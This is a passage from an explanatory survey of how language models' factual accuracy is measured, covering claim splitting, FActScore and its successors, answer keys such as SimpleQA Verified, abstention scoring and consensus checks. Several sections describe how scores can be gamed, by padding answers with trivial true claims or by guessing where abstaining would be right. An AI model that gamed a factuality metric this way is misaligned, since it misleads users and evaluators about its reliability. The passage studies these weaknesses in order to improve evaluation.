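The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of the grading model's judgments by hand. They also counted a statement as a failure if the page contradicted it or didn't mention it, or if the grading model's judgment was inconclusive. The software also assigned a link at the end of a passage to every preceding sentence without its own link. If the link was intended for only the last sentence, the others could be marked as failures even though they didn't cite that page.

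## Free text: splitting it into claims and checking each one

Free text has no separate fields to mark right or wrong, as a citation or data record does, and a single sentence can be partly true. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) counted about 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in biographies by ChatGPT, and found that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Most checkers therefore split a text into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and check those.

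Suppose a model writes: "Peano was a brilliant man. He taught in Bologna and published his axioms for arithmetic in 1889." The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Split the text into atomic claims. The second sentence becomes "He taught in Bologna" and "He published his axioms for arithmetic in 1889."
2. Rewrite each claim so that it stands alone. Here "He" becomes "Giuseppe Peano".
3. Drop whatever nobody can check, such as the opinion that Peano was brilliant.
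4. Retrieve evidence for each remaining claim from an encyclopedia or a web search.
5. Judge whether the evidence supports each claim. A good biography of Peano will support the date but not Bologna, because he taught in Turin.
6. Combine the verdicts. The evidence supports one of the two claims, so the text scores 50%.

A language model usually does all of this except the search and the final arithmetic.

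### From FActScore to trained checkers

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. A model split each biography into atomic facts, and freelancers corrected the list and compared every fact with Wikipedia. A system's FActScore is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the biographies it wrote, excluding refusals. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became rarer in training text, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about rarely mentioned facts. All three systems made more errors later in a biography.

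The human checks cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built an automatic version, which estimated the human scores with an error below 2%. The score depends on three assumptions: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because the first and third assumptions roughly hold for them.

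In 2024, Wei and colleagues extended the procedure beyond biographies with SAFE, which searches the web for evidence. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) says SAFE added two steps, one that replaces vague references and one that removes claims irrelevant to the question. VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only verifiable claims and uses neighbouring sentences as context, so it doesn't need a separate rewriting step.

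More recent methods mostly change how the checker searches and judges. *MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) has several models debate each claim before another model gives the verdict. FactReasoner (2025) uses all the passages that support or contradict a claim, including those retrieved for other claims, to calculate the probability that the claim is true. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) builds on FactReasoner.

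*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model to run the whole procedure. The model groups claims about the same person or thing, searches only when its confidence about a group is low, and reuses what it finds. The best version needed about three searches per text, compared with 19 for VeriScore and 107 for SAFE. Searching this little works only if the model correctly identifies which claims need checking. Before this training, the same model, working without search, labelled about 89% of unsupported claims as supported. EAVer still mislabelled 42% of them on one benchmark and 36% on another.

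### Precision, recall and F1 at K

A model can get a high FActScore by saying very little. Later methods therefore combine precision with a measure of how much the answer says. If an answer makes T claims and the evidence supports S of them, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, following Wei and colleagues, define

> precision = S ÷ T
>
> recall at K = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is larger than K
>
> F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall at K ÷ (precision + recall at K)

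F1 is 0 if S is 0. K is the number of supported claims at which an answer gets full marks for recall. The first two rows below show how the measures treat a longer and a shorter answer when K is 16. The third row is the longer answer again, with ten trivial but true claims added:

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall at 16 | F1 at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
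| Shorter | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.125 | 0.22 |
| Longer, padded | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The shorter answer has higher precision, although it may leave out nearly everything the reader wanted. The longer answer has a higher F1, but only because K is 16. If K were 2, both original answers would have full recall, and the shorter one would again score higher, 1.00 to 0.89.

K is therefore an assumption about how many claims a good answer should contain. Researchers often set it to the median number of claims in a collection of answers. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) object in *Beyond Precision* that this makes the target depend on the models under test, when it should depend on the question. Someone who asks whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan may want only one claim. With K at 16, a correct one-claim answer gets an F1 of 0.12. Amatya and colleagues found that the choice of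 K changed scores more than any of the five training methods they compared.

Recall at K also counts claims regardless of what they say, so padding raises it. In the padded answer, ten statements as trivial as "Peano was a person" raise F1 from 0.62 to 0.95, even though the two original errors remain. Amatya and colleagues found that removing supported claims unrelated to the prompt lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every model that wrote long answers. In FActScore's original human scoring, facts that annotators marked as irrelevant earned no credit, but the automatic version credits any fact the source supports. SAFE's relevance step was meant to keep irrelevant claims from earning credit, but the VeriScore paper argued that it also removed many claims worth checking.

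Even among relevant claims, some matter much more than others. Ning and colleagues give two answers to a question about the largest ethnic minority in China and its culture. The first correctly names the Zhuang but says that their population exceeds 18 million, where the answer key says 19 million. The second names the Han, who are the majority. Each answer has four claims with one marked wrong, so both have a precision of 0.75, but only the second gets the main point wrong. (Strictly, a population above 19 million also exceeds 18 million, so the first answer's only "error" is doubtful.)

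Such main points make up a small part of most answers. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, split the answers of eleven models into 1,913 claims. The questions came from misleading information on Japanese social media. Annotators judged that 25% of the claims answered the question directly, 65% gave supplementary information and 9% were irrelevant. All six models tested as checkers were less accurate on the direct answers than on the supplementary claims. An average over all claims hides this because most of them are supplementary claims, which matter less.

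Jafari and colleagues propose to measure recall against a list of facts that the answer should contain. Software retrieves documents about the question and a language model extracts facts from them. Another model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The two ratings give

> importance = α × (relevance − 1) ÷ 4 + β × (salience − 1) ÷ 4
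>
> weighted recall = importance of the facts covered ÷ importance of all listed facts

where α and β set the balance between the two ratings. Suppose the list for the ambulance question has three facts: the call is free, the hospital may charge for treatment, and the number is 119. If α and β are both 0.5, and the first fact gets two ratings of 5 and the others get ratings of 3, their importance is 1, 0.5 and 0.5. An answer that says only that the call is free covers one fact in three but has a weighted recall of 0.5. An answer that gives the other two facts and omits the main one also gets 0.5, down from 0.67 without weights.

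This is better than counting claims because it measures what the answer left out. Someone still has to choose the list's length, by setting either a number of facts or a minimum importance, so part of the problem with K returns. The list's quality also depends on the retrieved documents and the model's ratings. Jafari and colleagues report that models cover the most important facts better than the full list. They also conclude that models do better on precision than on recall, but on LongFact, a set of prompts about 38 topics, three of the six models had higher recall than precision when all facts counted equally.

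### When splitting changes the meaning

A checker must split the text into claims before it can apply any of these formulas, and the split can be wrong. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two doctors reviewed 46 atomic facts that a language model had extracted from 20 sentences about health research. The quality was high overall, but the model sometimes turned a hedged finding into a definite one or left out the size of an effect. If "the drug may slightly reduce pain" becomes "the drug reduces pain," the checker is judging a claim that isn't in the text.

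*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that the original sentence supported only 86% of the claims that one splitting method produced. It also found that a text's FActScore changed with the method used to split it. It proposes comparing each claim with the original sentence before fact-checking it, and discarding any claim the sentence doesn't support. This removes claims that the splitting method invented but can't recover those it missed.

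The connection between claims is the easiest thing to lose when text is split. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a sentence that says Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both halves are true, so a checker that judges them separately will pass the sentence, even though the mountain's height doesn't explain the city's population.

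Splitting a text into claims can also lose the order of events. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) had a model retell the events of 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes in a false order. In one example, Mike's violence came before Amy broke up with him and went out with John. The false version puts the outing first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence. FActScore scored 50.5 at telling the true summaries from the false ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The model that did FActScore's checking scored 64.2 when it read each summary whole, which is still poor.

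The evidence on whether splitting helps overall is mixed. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting barely changed GPT-4's accuracy but cost two to four times as much. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports no consistent benefit across checkers and text lengths. When *Think Right, Not More* (2025) split numerical claims into yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell, mainly because some questions led the checker away from the central point.

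*CREDENCE* (2026), on the other hand, reports gains on all five of its benchmarks, from 0.2 percentage points on claims that were already simple to 25.8 on complex scientific ones. However, it describes its rule for combining verdicts in one place as a majority vote and in another as a rule that a single refuted part refutes the whole claim. A claim with two true parts and one false part would pass under the first rule but fail under the second.

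*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers an explanation for the disagreement. On one dataset, splitting raised the F1 score for verdicts by 0.06 when each part had its own evidence, and made almost no difference when every part got the same evidence as the whole claim. On another dataset without matched evidence, it lowered the score by 0.07. So splitting probably helps when a claim has several parts and the search can find evidence about each one.

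### Wrong pronouns and missed evidence

Rewriting a claim to stand alone means deciding who "he" or "whose" refers to. Min and colleagues found an error of this sort in a biography by PerplexityAI. According to Wikipedia, William Waldegrave's father held a title created for an earlier James Waldegrave, whose grandfather was James II. PerplexityAI wrote that James II was William's grandfather. A checker that made the same mistake while rewriting a correct text would create a false claim and count it as an error in the text. A checker can also make a false statement true by attaching it to the wrong person. Chiang and Lee cite earlier work on summaries in which automatic scores were a poor match for human judgments of pronoun errors.

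The search can fail even when the claim is clear. PerplexityAI wrote that Zamfir Arbore had worked for *Românul*. Annotators marked this as unsupported because Arbore's Wikipedia page didn't mention it, but the page about *Românul* did. An automatic search that retrieves passages only from a person's own page would make the same error.

Missed evidence probably also explains some of the very low scores in *Beyond Precision*. All six models had a precision of 14.1% or lower on biographies, far below what Min and colleagues measured for much older systems. The retrieved passages neither supported nor contradicted most of the failed claims. The reference lists built from those passages averaged 11.4 facts per person, while the models made roughly three times as many claims. Such low scores may be due more to gaps in the search than to errors in the biographies.

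### Two people in one biography

A text can be badly wrong even when every claim extracted from it is faithful to the text and has good evidence. Chiang and Lee asked Llama-2-13b-chat for a biography of Dick Hanley. Wikipedia has pages on two men of that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. The model described a single Dick Hanley who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports both dates, so the biography gets a FActScore of 100% even though it describes no real person.

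Splitting the text into claims hides this failure of reference. The checker finds that each claim is true of some Dick Hanley, but the reader needs to know whether all the claims are true of the same Dick Hanley. Rewriting the claims to stand alone makes the problem harder to notice, because "Dick Hanley died in 1970" looks complete even though its truth depends on which man the biography is about. Only the rest of the text could show which man that is.

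To measure the problem, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names from Wikipedia that belong to several people each, 4.6 on average. They gave language models the five Wikipedia passages that a search returned for each name and asked for a biography. They then scored the results with a modified measure, D-FActScore, which works in three steps:

1. Group the facts that a reader with no outside knowledge would take to be about the same person.
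2. Find the real person who best matches each group.
3. Check every fact in the group against that person's page only.

Annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models. The last two columns give the average number of people that a reader would think the text describes and the number whose facts it actually contains:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People described | People in the facts |
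|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

ChatGPT mostly kept the namesakes apart and wrote about each in turn. Llama almost always wrote as if there were one person, and its score fell by 16.4 points when all the facts had to be true of the same person. Llama ranks above Tulu on FActScore but below it on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee noticed that Llama tended to copy sentences from the passages, which gives each fact good support but doesn't keep the people apart.

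The experiment shows that a score based on separate claims can miss merged biographies almost entirely. It doesn't show how often they occur in ordinary use, because Chiang and Lee chose ambiguous names, the passages often covered several people, and the models date from 2023.

D-FActScore compares each group of facts with the best-matching person, so a merged biography still gets credit for every fact about that person. A biography of John Hemming that combined three men scored 71%, though none of them had the life it described. I think a checker should report a merged identity as a separate error, because a percentage of correct facts doesn't show it. The automatic version is also less sensitive than human annotators, finding a gap of 8.9 points for Llama where they found 16.4.

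### ElementCheck

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) keeps each sentence whole to reduce the noise from splitting. The program replaces pronouns and drops sentences that state nothing checkable. It then extracts pairs of entities that the sentence explicitly connects, such as A and B in "A discovered B in 1970". The pairs make up a graph, with entities as points and connections as lines.

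The program uses the graph to choose how to check the sentence. If all the points are connected and no two are more than three steps apart, the program treats the sentence as simple and judges it whole against ten search results. Otherwise it judges each pair separately, with the full sentence as context. The sentence is refuted if any pair is refuted, and passes if the evidence supports every pair. If some pairs remain undecided, the program writes a new claim about that part of the sentence, searches again and judges the new claim.

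Wang and colleagues tested this on 5,020 sentences from 380 model responses and on two smaller scientific benchmarks, running the checks with five language models. Their main score multiplies coverage, the share of sentences that receive a verdict, by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported sentences and the accuracy on unsupported ones. ElementCheck had the highest average score with each of the five models. It scored 52.4% with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 51.6% for SAFE, and 65.9% with the largest Qwen3 model, compared with 54.1% for VeriScore.

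The coverage part of this score favours methods that work with sentences. A method that works with claims gets credit only if software can match its claims to the original sentences, so it may lose coverage just by rewording them. A fairer comparison uses the 2,468 sentences that ElementCheck, VeriScore and a third method all covered with GPT-4o-mini. On these, ElementCheck and VeriScore did not differ significantly at finding unsupported sentences, with balanced accuracies of 73.8% and 74.4%. ElementCheck did better, by 57.1% to 51.8%, when the checker also had to separate refuted sentences from those with too little evidence. It also used about 21 searches per response, compared with 34 for VeriScore.

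Most of the gain within ElementCheck seems to come from the second search. In a test without the graph, adding that search raised balanced accuracy from 55.3% to 70.5%, and the share of unsupported sentences that the program caught from 16% to 52%. Doubling the number of results in the first search didn't help. The graph mainly reduces the number of second checks. It cut the share of sentences that went through one from 58.6% to 21.4% with no loss of balanced accuracy. But choosing sentences for that check by their graph was less than one point better than choosing them by length, by number of entities or at random.

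Wang and colleagues acknowledge that weaker models may miss sentences worth checking, and that their method only partly handles facts and causes that span several paragraphs. It also has to resolve pronouns before checking a sentence, so it can still attribute a statement to the wrong person. ElementCheck might flag a single sentence that gave Dick Hanley's birth as 1936 and his death as 1970, because no source describes such a man, but it would probably pass both dates if they were in separate sentences.

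## What claims are checked against: sources, answer keys and agreement

None of the checks described so far compares an output with the world directly. They compare it with a reference, and errors in the reference lead to wrong verdicts. For example, a checker that judges "Dick Hanley died in 1970" compares the claim with a Wikipedia page. If the page has the wrong year, a biography with the correct year will fail and one that repeats the mistake will pass.

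People can sometimes check a claim by looking for themselves, but they are still comparing it with an observation, which may be mistaken. Checking software can rarely do even this. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) built software that checks long research reports written by AI agents. They describe it as an expert literature reviewer and concede that it can't run an experiment when the literature doesn't address a question or gives conflicting answers.

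### Faults in sources

Huang and colleagues object to checking a report only against the sources it cites, because those may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. Their software searches the wider literature instead. But a checker whose search found the 2011 arsenic paper and missed its retraction would still accept the sentence "GFAJ-1 can build its DNA with arsenic" about the bacterium GFAJ-1.

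A wider search helps only if the additional sources are independent. If nine web pages copied a birth date from a tenth, all ten are no better evidence than the original page. Citations already have this problem, as Google Scholar's entries for nonexistent papers show. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* warns that later authors may copy an invented citation once it has passed peer review. If a model invented the citation, a checker that finds it in the index is comparing one model's output with another's, and can't tell this from the index entry.

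### Refuted and not found

A source can also leave a claim undecided. Suppose a biography says that Peano spent his whole teaching career in Turin. It refutes "Peano taught in Bologna", but it neither supports nor refutes "Peano owned a bicycle". If the biography said only that he taught in Turin, it wouldn't refute the Bologna claim either, since he could have taught in both places. An omission is evidence against a claim only to the extent that the source would have mentioned the fact if it were true.

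Many checkers ignore this difference. Huang and colleagues tested several on 621 claims from research reports, labeling each claim either supported or unsupported, so "unsupported" covered both contradicted and undecided claims. VeriScore accepted only 37% of the supported claims and SAFE 41%. These checkers match claims with short passages from search results, and Huang and colleagues explain that such checkers often answer "unsupported" when the search fails. The published figures imply that about 60% of the claims were supported, so a program that called every claim supported would have been right more often than VeriScore (52.5%) or SAFE (55.9%).

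The opposite mistake is to accept a source as support for a claim when it only covers the same subject. GPT-Researcher, a research agent that Huang and colleagues used as a checker, accepted 98.9% of the supported claims, but a third of the claims it accepted were unsupported.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* audits 69,557 citations produced by ten models. A program scored each citation from 0 to 100 for its similarity to records in three databases. The audit counts every citation below 80 as hallucinated, which gives an overall rate of 41.7%. But a score below 80 means only that the program didn't find a close match, so this rate can include real works. When another model searched the web for 75 citations that had scored between 65 and 79, it found that 71 were real. It also found 8 real works among 75 citations with lower scores.

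If those samples are representative, about 60% of the "hallucinated" citations point to real works, often under a garbled title. Lowering the threshold to 65 reduces the overall rate to 17.4%. The 60% is a rough estimate, because the samples are small and a language model judged them, but the lower rate is still much closer to the share of citations that are fabricated.

### Statements with no usable standard

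For some statements, a better search wouldn't help:

| Statement | What is missing | Related statement that a checker could test |
|---|---|---|
| Peano published many papers. | A number that counts as "many" | Peano published more than 100 papers. |
| Peano was a brilliant man. | An agreed measure of brilliance | Bertrand Russell praised Peano's work. |
| Universities will still teach Peano's axioms in 2100. | The outcome | Universities teach Peano's axioms now. |
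| Peano was nervous before his first lecture. | A record of how he felt | Peano wrote in a letter that he had been nervous. |

The statements in the last column are different claims from the originals, so a verdict on one doesn't settle the original. For example, Russell could have praised a mediocre mathematician. The prediction can be checked in 2100, and someone could find a diary describing the lecture, but until then a checker should abstain.

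Factual questions can also lack an available answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give the example of a birthday that no public source lists. Because of such questions, they point out, better search can't bring accuracy to 100% on everything people ask.

### Answer keys and their errors

An answer key removes the need to search during the test because someone has already decided the right answers. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions, each with an answer and at least two web addresses, supplied by different people. A language model compares each response with the key and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

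Answer keys also depend on sources. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) used Wikipedia to confirm the answers to all 2,104 questions in its test of factual recall. A correct answer would be marked wrong if Wikipedia was mistaken on that point.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found wrong answers and many near-duplicates in SimpleQA. For example, 119 questions asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded. They cut the set to 1,000 questions and repaired several kinds of fault in the key:

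- Where sources gave different answers or a question was ambiguous, they corrected the key if they could and otherwise removed the question. This took out 101 questions.
- They removed another 44 questions with numerical answers because the sources didn't agree with the key to within 5%.
- Some keys gave a full date when the question asked only for a month and year, or the reverse. They changed these to match the question.
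- They gave many numerical answers an acceptable range. The original grader had rejected 8,333 as the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 because the key said 8,282. The new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365.

Adding accepted ranges to the answer key raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions, so a two-point gap between models on the old test may mean little. Some ranges are arguably too wide. For a question about the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, the key now accepts answers off by 100,000.

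Haas and colleagues may have favoured questions with wrong answer keys, despite their efforts to repair the set. When several questions shared a source, they preferred one that three leading models had all got wrong, and a wrong key causes correct answers to be marked wrong. They reconciled the sources afterwards, which probably removed many of these questions. Models with search tools score almost perfectly on the final set, so few of its answers can conflict with what a search finds. This is good evidence that the key is accurate, but it isn't fully independent, because models with search also helped to find the conflicts.

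### How scoring treats abstention

SimpleQA's main score combines the share of all questions that a model answers correctly with the share of its attempted answers that are correct. It is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

> F1 = 2 × correct answers ÷ (all questions + attempted questions)

An abstention therefore costs less than a wrong answer, because it doesn't add to the number of attempts. But the difference is small, as four models' results on SimpleQA Verified show:

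| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 69.1% | 3.1% | 28.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| o4-mini | 23.0% | 73.5% | 3.5% | 23.4% |

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have almost the same F1, but Gemini gave more than four times as many wrong answers. If only correct answers counted, o4-mini would score higher than GPT-5 Mini, even though it answered nearly three quarters of the questions incorrectly.

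Under the formula, attempting one more question raises the expected F1 if the chance of being right is more than half the current F1. For GPT-5 Mini, that threshold is 12.3%, so a developer could raise its score by training it to guess even when it would usually be wrong.

Penalizing errors changes this. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −L, then a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − L(1 − p). It beats abstaining when

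> p > L ÷ (1 + L)

A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50%, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

Kalai and colleagues used the original SimpleQA to show how the choice of score affects whether a developer would adopt a method for reducing errors. They had each model answer every question twice and then judge whether its two answers were consistent. If so, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The last two columns subtract the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1:

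| Model | Correct, without filter | Correct, with filter | Correct minus wrong, without filter | Correct minus wrong, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 7 | 14 |

The filter lowered every model's accuracy but improved its score on the measure that penalizes errors, so a developer competing on accuracy would have left the filter out.

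Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, including the penalty for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 1, this raised Grok 4's score without the filter from 2 to 22. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the filter, so they would have scored higher by never answering. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, and a model that abstains well when the question states the penalty may not do so otherwise.

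A more recent result also combines high accuracy with many errors. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 57% on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by the company Artificial Analysis. This was the highest accuracy on the test at the time, but the model's hallucination rate was nearly nine in ten. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so the hallucination rate presumably covers only the 43% of questions that the model didn't get right. That would make just under 39% of all its responses wrong.

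### Expert labels that others can challenge

A short question about a date usually has a settled answer. Labeling a claim in a research report may require reading several papers, so developers of tests that use such claims often turn to experts. Huang and colleagues measured how reliable those experts are.

The researchers recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as control theory and public health. Each specialist proposed research questions in an area where they had published as first author, then checked claims from three AI-written reports on those questions. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. About four in five of these tests contained a planted error, such as a reversed cause and effect. The other hidden tests were narrow claims that the cited source clearly supported.

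The experts labelled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Rejecting every claim would have scored about 80%, so the experts were evidently too willing to accept what they read. The figures imply that they missed roughly a quarter to a half of the planted errors. Their accuracy on ordinary claims could be quite different, because far fewer of those are false.

Huang and colleagues then let software challenge the experts' labels, in a procedure they call Audit-then-Score:

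1. A checking program gives its own verdict on each claim.
2. Where the verdict differs from the current label, the program submits its evidence and reasoning.
3. An auditor, here the expert, compares this with the reasoning behind the current label and keeps the stronger case.
4. The benchmark adopts the accepted changes, and only then does the program get a score.

The experts' accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and then 90.9% over three rounds with increasingly capable programs. Most of the improvement came from experts correcting their own mistakes when the program was right. In a breakdown of how experts responded to a program, this happened on 22.4% of the hidden claims, while the program misled them on 2.8%. On another 11.2%, both the expert and the program were wrong, and the expert stayed wrong. The procedure sends a claim to the auditor only when the program disagrees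 with the label, so it can't correct an error that the program and the label share.

The first round of labelling took 65.5% of the experts' time, and the three audits took the rest. The benchmark, DeepFact-Bench, has 944 claims from 20 reports, with a label and the reasoning behind it for each claim. Because labels can change, a score can be interpreted only if the benchmark version is known.

Huang and colleagues' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, scored 83.4% on the benchmark, compared with 69.1% for the best alternative. But DeepFact-Eval also proposed label changes in two of the three audits, so the final labels may favour its way of interpreting evidence. The researchers acknowledge this risk for future versions and plan a new expert audit whenever changes affect more than 5% of the labels. They also tested DeepFact-Eval on older benchmarks, including SciFact, a set of scientific claims,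 where it agreed with 84.6% of the labels. After reviewing the disagreements, they estimated its real accuracy at 94.7%. That estimate is probably too high, because reviewing disagreements can uncover wrong labels that the checker contradicted but not wrong labels that it matched.

### Repeated answers from one model

Some checks use no source or answer key at all, and ask instead whether a model gives the same answer again. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if the model knew it. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. At least two of these had to be wrong, and a checker could tell without knowing the right date. (They were all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.)

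*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes this kind of error as confabulation: the model lacks the knowledge to answer and responds anyway, so its answers tend to be arbitrary and to vary. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues used to detect confabulations in 2024, measures that variation. A program samples several answers to a question and groups those with the same meaning, so that "Turin" and "He taught in Turin" count as one answer. It then calculates

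> entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the share of the answers in each group. If ten answers all mean the same, the entropy is 0. If eight say Turin and two say Bologna, it is 0.72, and if all ten differ, it is 3.32. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

Low entropy is weaker evidence that the answer is right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that consistent, systematic errors can escape such methods, and cites earlier work in which models repeated common human misconceptions. The two-answer filter that Kalai and colleagues tested suggests how common repeated errors are. Judging by the scores, it cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% of questions to 9%, and GPT-5's and Grok 4's by a similar proportion. But Claude Opus 4.5's fell only from about 30% to 20%, so roughly two thirds of its errors passed the filter.

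Long answers create a further problem, because one early mistake can shape everything after it. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes a model that got a historical figure's profession wrong and then invented a life story to match. Several samples of the biography agreed closely, but the model gave inconsistent answers when asked only about the person's profession in a separate session.

Fan and colleagues turn each claim in a long answer into up to three short questions. The model answers them several times without seeing the original text, then estimates how far those answers contradict what it wrote. A claim's "faithfulness" score is 1 minus the average contradiction. On biographies, the average score was 0.93 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for Mistral. On the better-known topics in LongFact, all five models with reported averages scored above 0.9.

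"Faithfulness" here means agreement with the model's other answers, not with a source. The method can expose a detail the model made up to fit its story, but a model that always gives the same wrong profession would still get a perfect score.

### Agreement among models

Asking several models can help if they make different mistakes. Suppose two models each have a probability p of answering correctly, independently of each other, and s is the chance that their answers match when both are wrong. If they agree, then

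> probability that the answer is right = p² ÷ (p² + s × (1 − p)²)

For a birthday question with p = 0.3, wrong guesses spread evenly over the other 364 dates would match only once in 364 cases (s = 1/364). Agreement would then raise the probability that the answer is right from 30% to 98.5%. But if both models had learned from websites with the same mistake, s might be 0.5, and the probability would be only 27%, slightly lower than before they agreed. On true-or-false questions s is always 1, because there is only one wrong answer.

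Citations resemble the birthday case, because there are countless ways to invent a paper. In the citation audit, 16.5% of the titles that only one model cited matched a paper in the databases, compared with 87.4% of those that two models cited and 95.6% of those that three or more cited. (The audit elsewhere gives 91.8% for three models, which would fit if it means exactly three.) Matches were also more common when a single model repeated a citation. Of the citations that appeared in only one of three runs, 28.6% matched, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared at least twice.

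These differences are large, but they don't come only from the contrast between real and invented papers. The audit compares titles, and a real paper's title is seldom garbled the same way twice, so a real paper with a garbled title tends to count both as cited by only one model and as a failed match. The filters also discard some real papers, including the 16.5% of single-model titles that did match. Obscure papers are probably the most likely to be discarded. The typical real paper that a model cited had itself been cited between 359 and about 1,130 times, compared with 50 to 100 times for the typical paper in these fields.

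Agreement between related models is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated ones. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared 54% of the titles that either produced, while most pairs of models shared 15% to 25%. Two models from the same developer may have learned the same errors, so a check that relies on consensus should use models that were trained differently.

### Whether coherence is all anyone has

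Someone could object that outside evidence is just more agreement. A checker compares a sentence with a database, which is also text, and can test the database only against other records. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1983 that only another belief can count as a reason for holding a belief. On this view, a match between an output and a birth register is the same kind of thing as a match between two outputs.

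A checker can only compare one representation with another, so it matters how each was produced. If Peano had been born a day later, the clerk who registered his birth would probably have written a different date. Asking a model for the date a tenth time adds no such connection to the birth, because the tenth answer comes from the same training as the other nine. The register can be wrong, but checking against it could reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

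The arsenic dispute shows the same difference. Another language model trained on the 2011 paper could only have repeated the paper's claim. Researchers who grew the bacterium and found no arsenic in its DNA ran a test that could have supported or contradicted that claim. Their report is also text that a checker has to compare with the original, but it is useful because its evidence came from the bacterium rather than from the 2011 paper.

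Agreement among sources or models is the strongest evidence when each would probably have given a different answer if the facts had been different, and when they don't share causes of error. A checker can often investigate whether these conditions hold by finding out where a web page got its date or which models have the same developer, but can't tell from the number of outputs that agree.

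## How often checkers are wrong, and what a flag is worth

Measuring how often a checker is wrong requires items already known to be correct or incorrect. For citations, Kim and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,526 entries, of which 1,036 describe real papers correctly and each of the other 1,490 has one of 14 kinds of error. A checker can find some errors with a single lookup, such as an identifier that leads nowhere. It can find others only by comparing several fields, as when a real title appears with another paper's authors. The hardest errors to catch include titles that are off by a word or two, like "Attention Is All You Want" for "Attention Is All You Need".

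Thirteen independent checkers were tested on 1,119 of the entries. One was a program that only tests whether the identifier works. The other twelve were language models that judged each citation from memory. Detection rates ranged from 21.8% to 91.6%, and false-positive rates from 4.3% to 70.2%. Nearly all the models did worst on swapped authors and almost-right titles, which take exact knowledge of the paper to detect. GPT-5.1, for example, caught every entry with placeholder authors like "John Doe" but only 44.8% of those with another paper's authors.

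### Counting the flags

Suppose an editor runs Claude Opus 4.7, which had a detection rate of 90.6% and a false-positive rate of 15.4%, on 1,000 citations. If 2% of them are bad, the editor can work out what a flag is worth by counting:

1. There are 20 bad citations, and the model flags 90.6% of them, or about 18.
2. There are 980 good citations, and the model flags 15.4% of them, or about 151.
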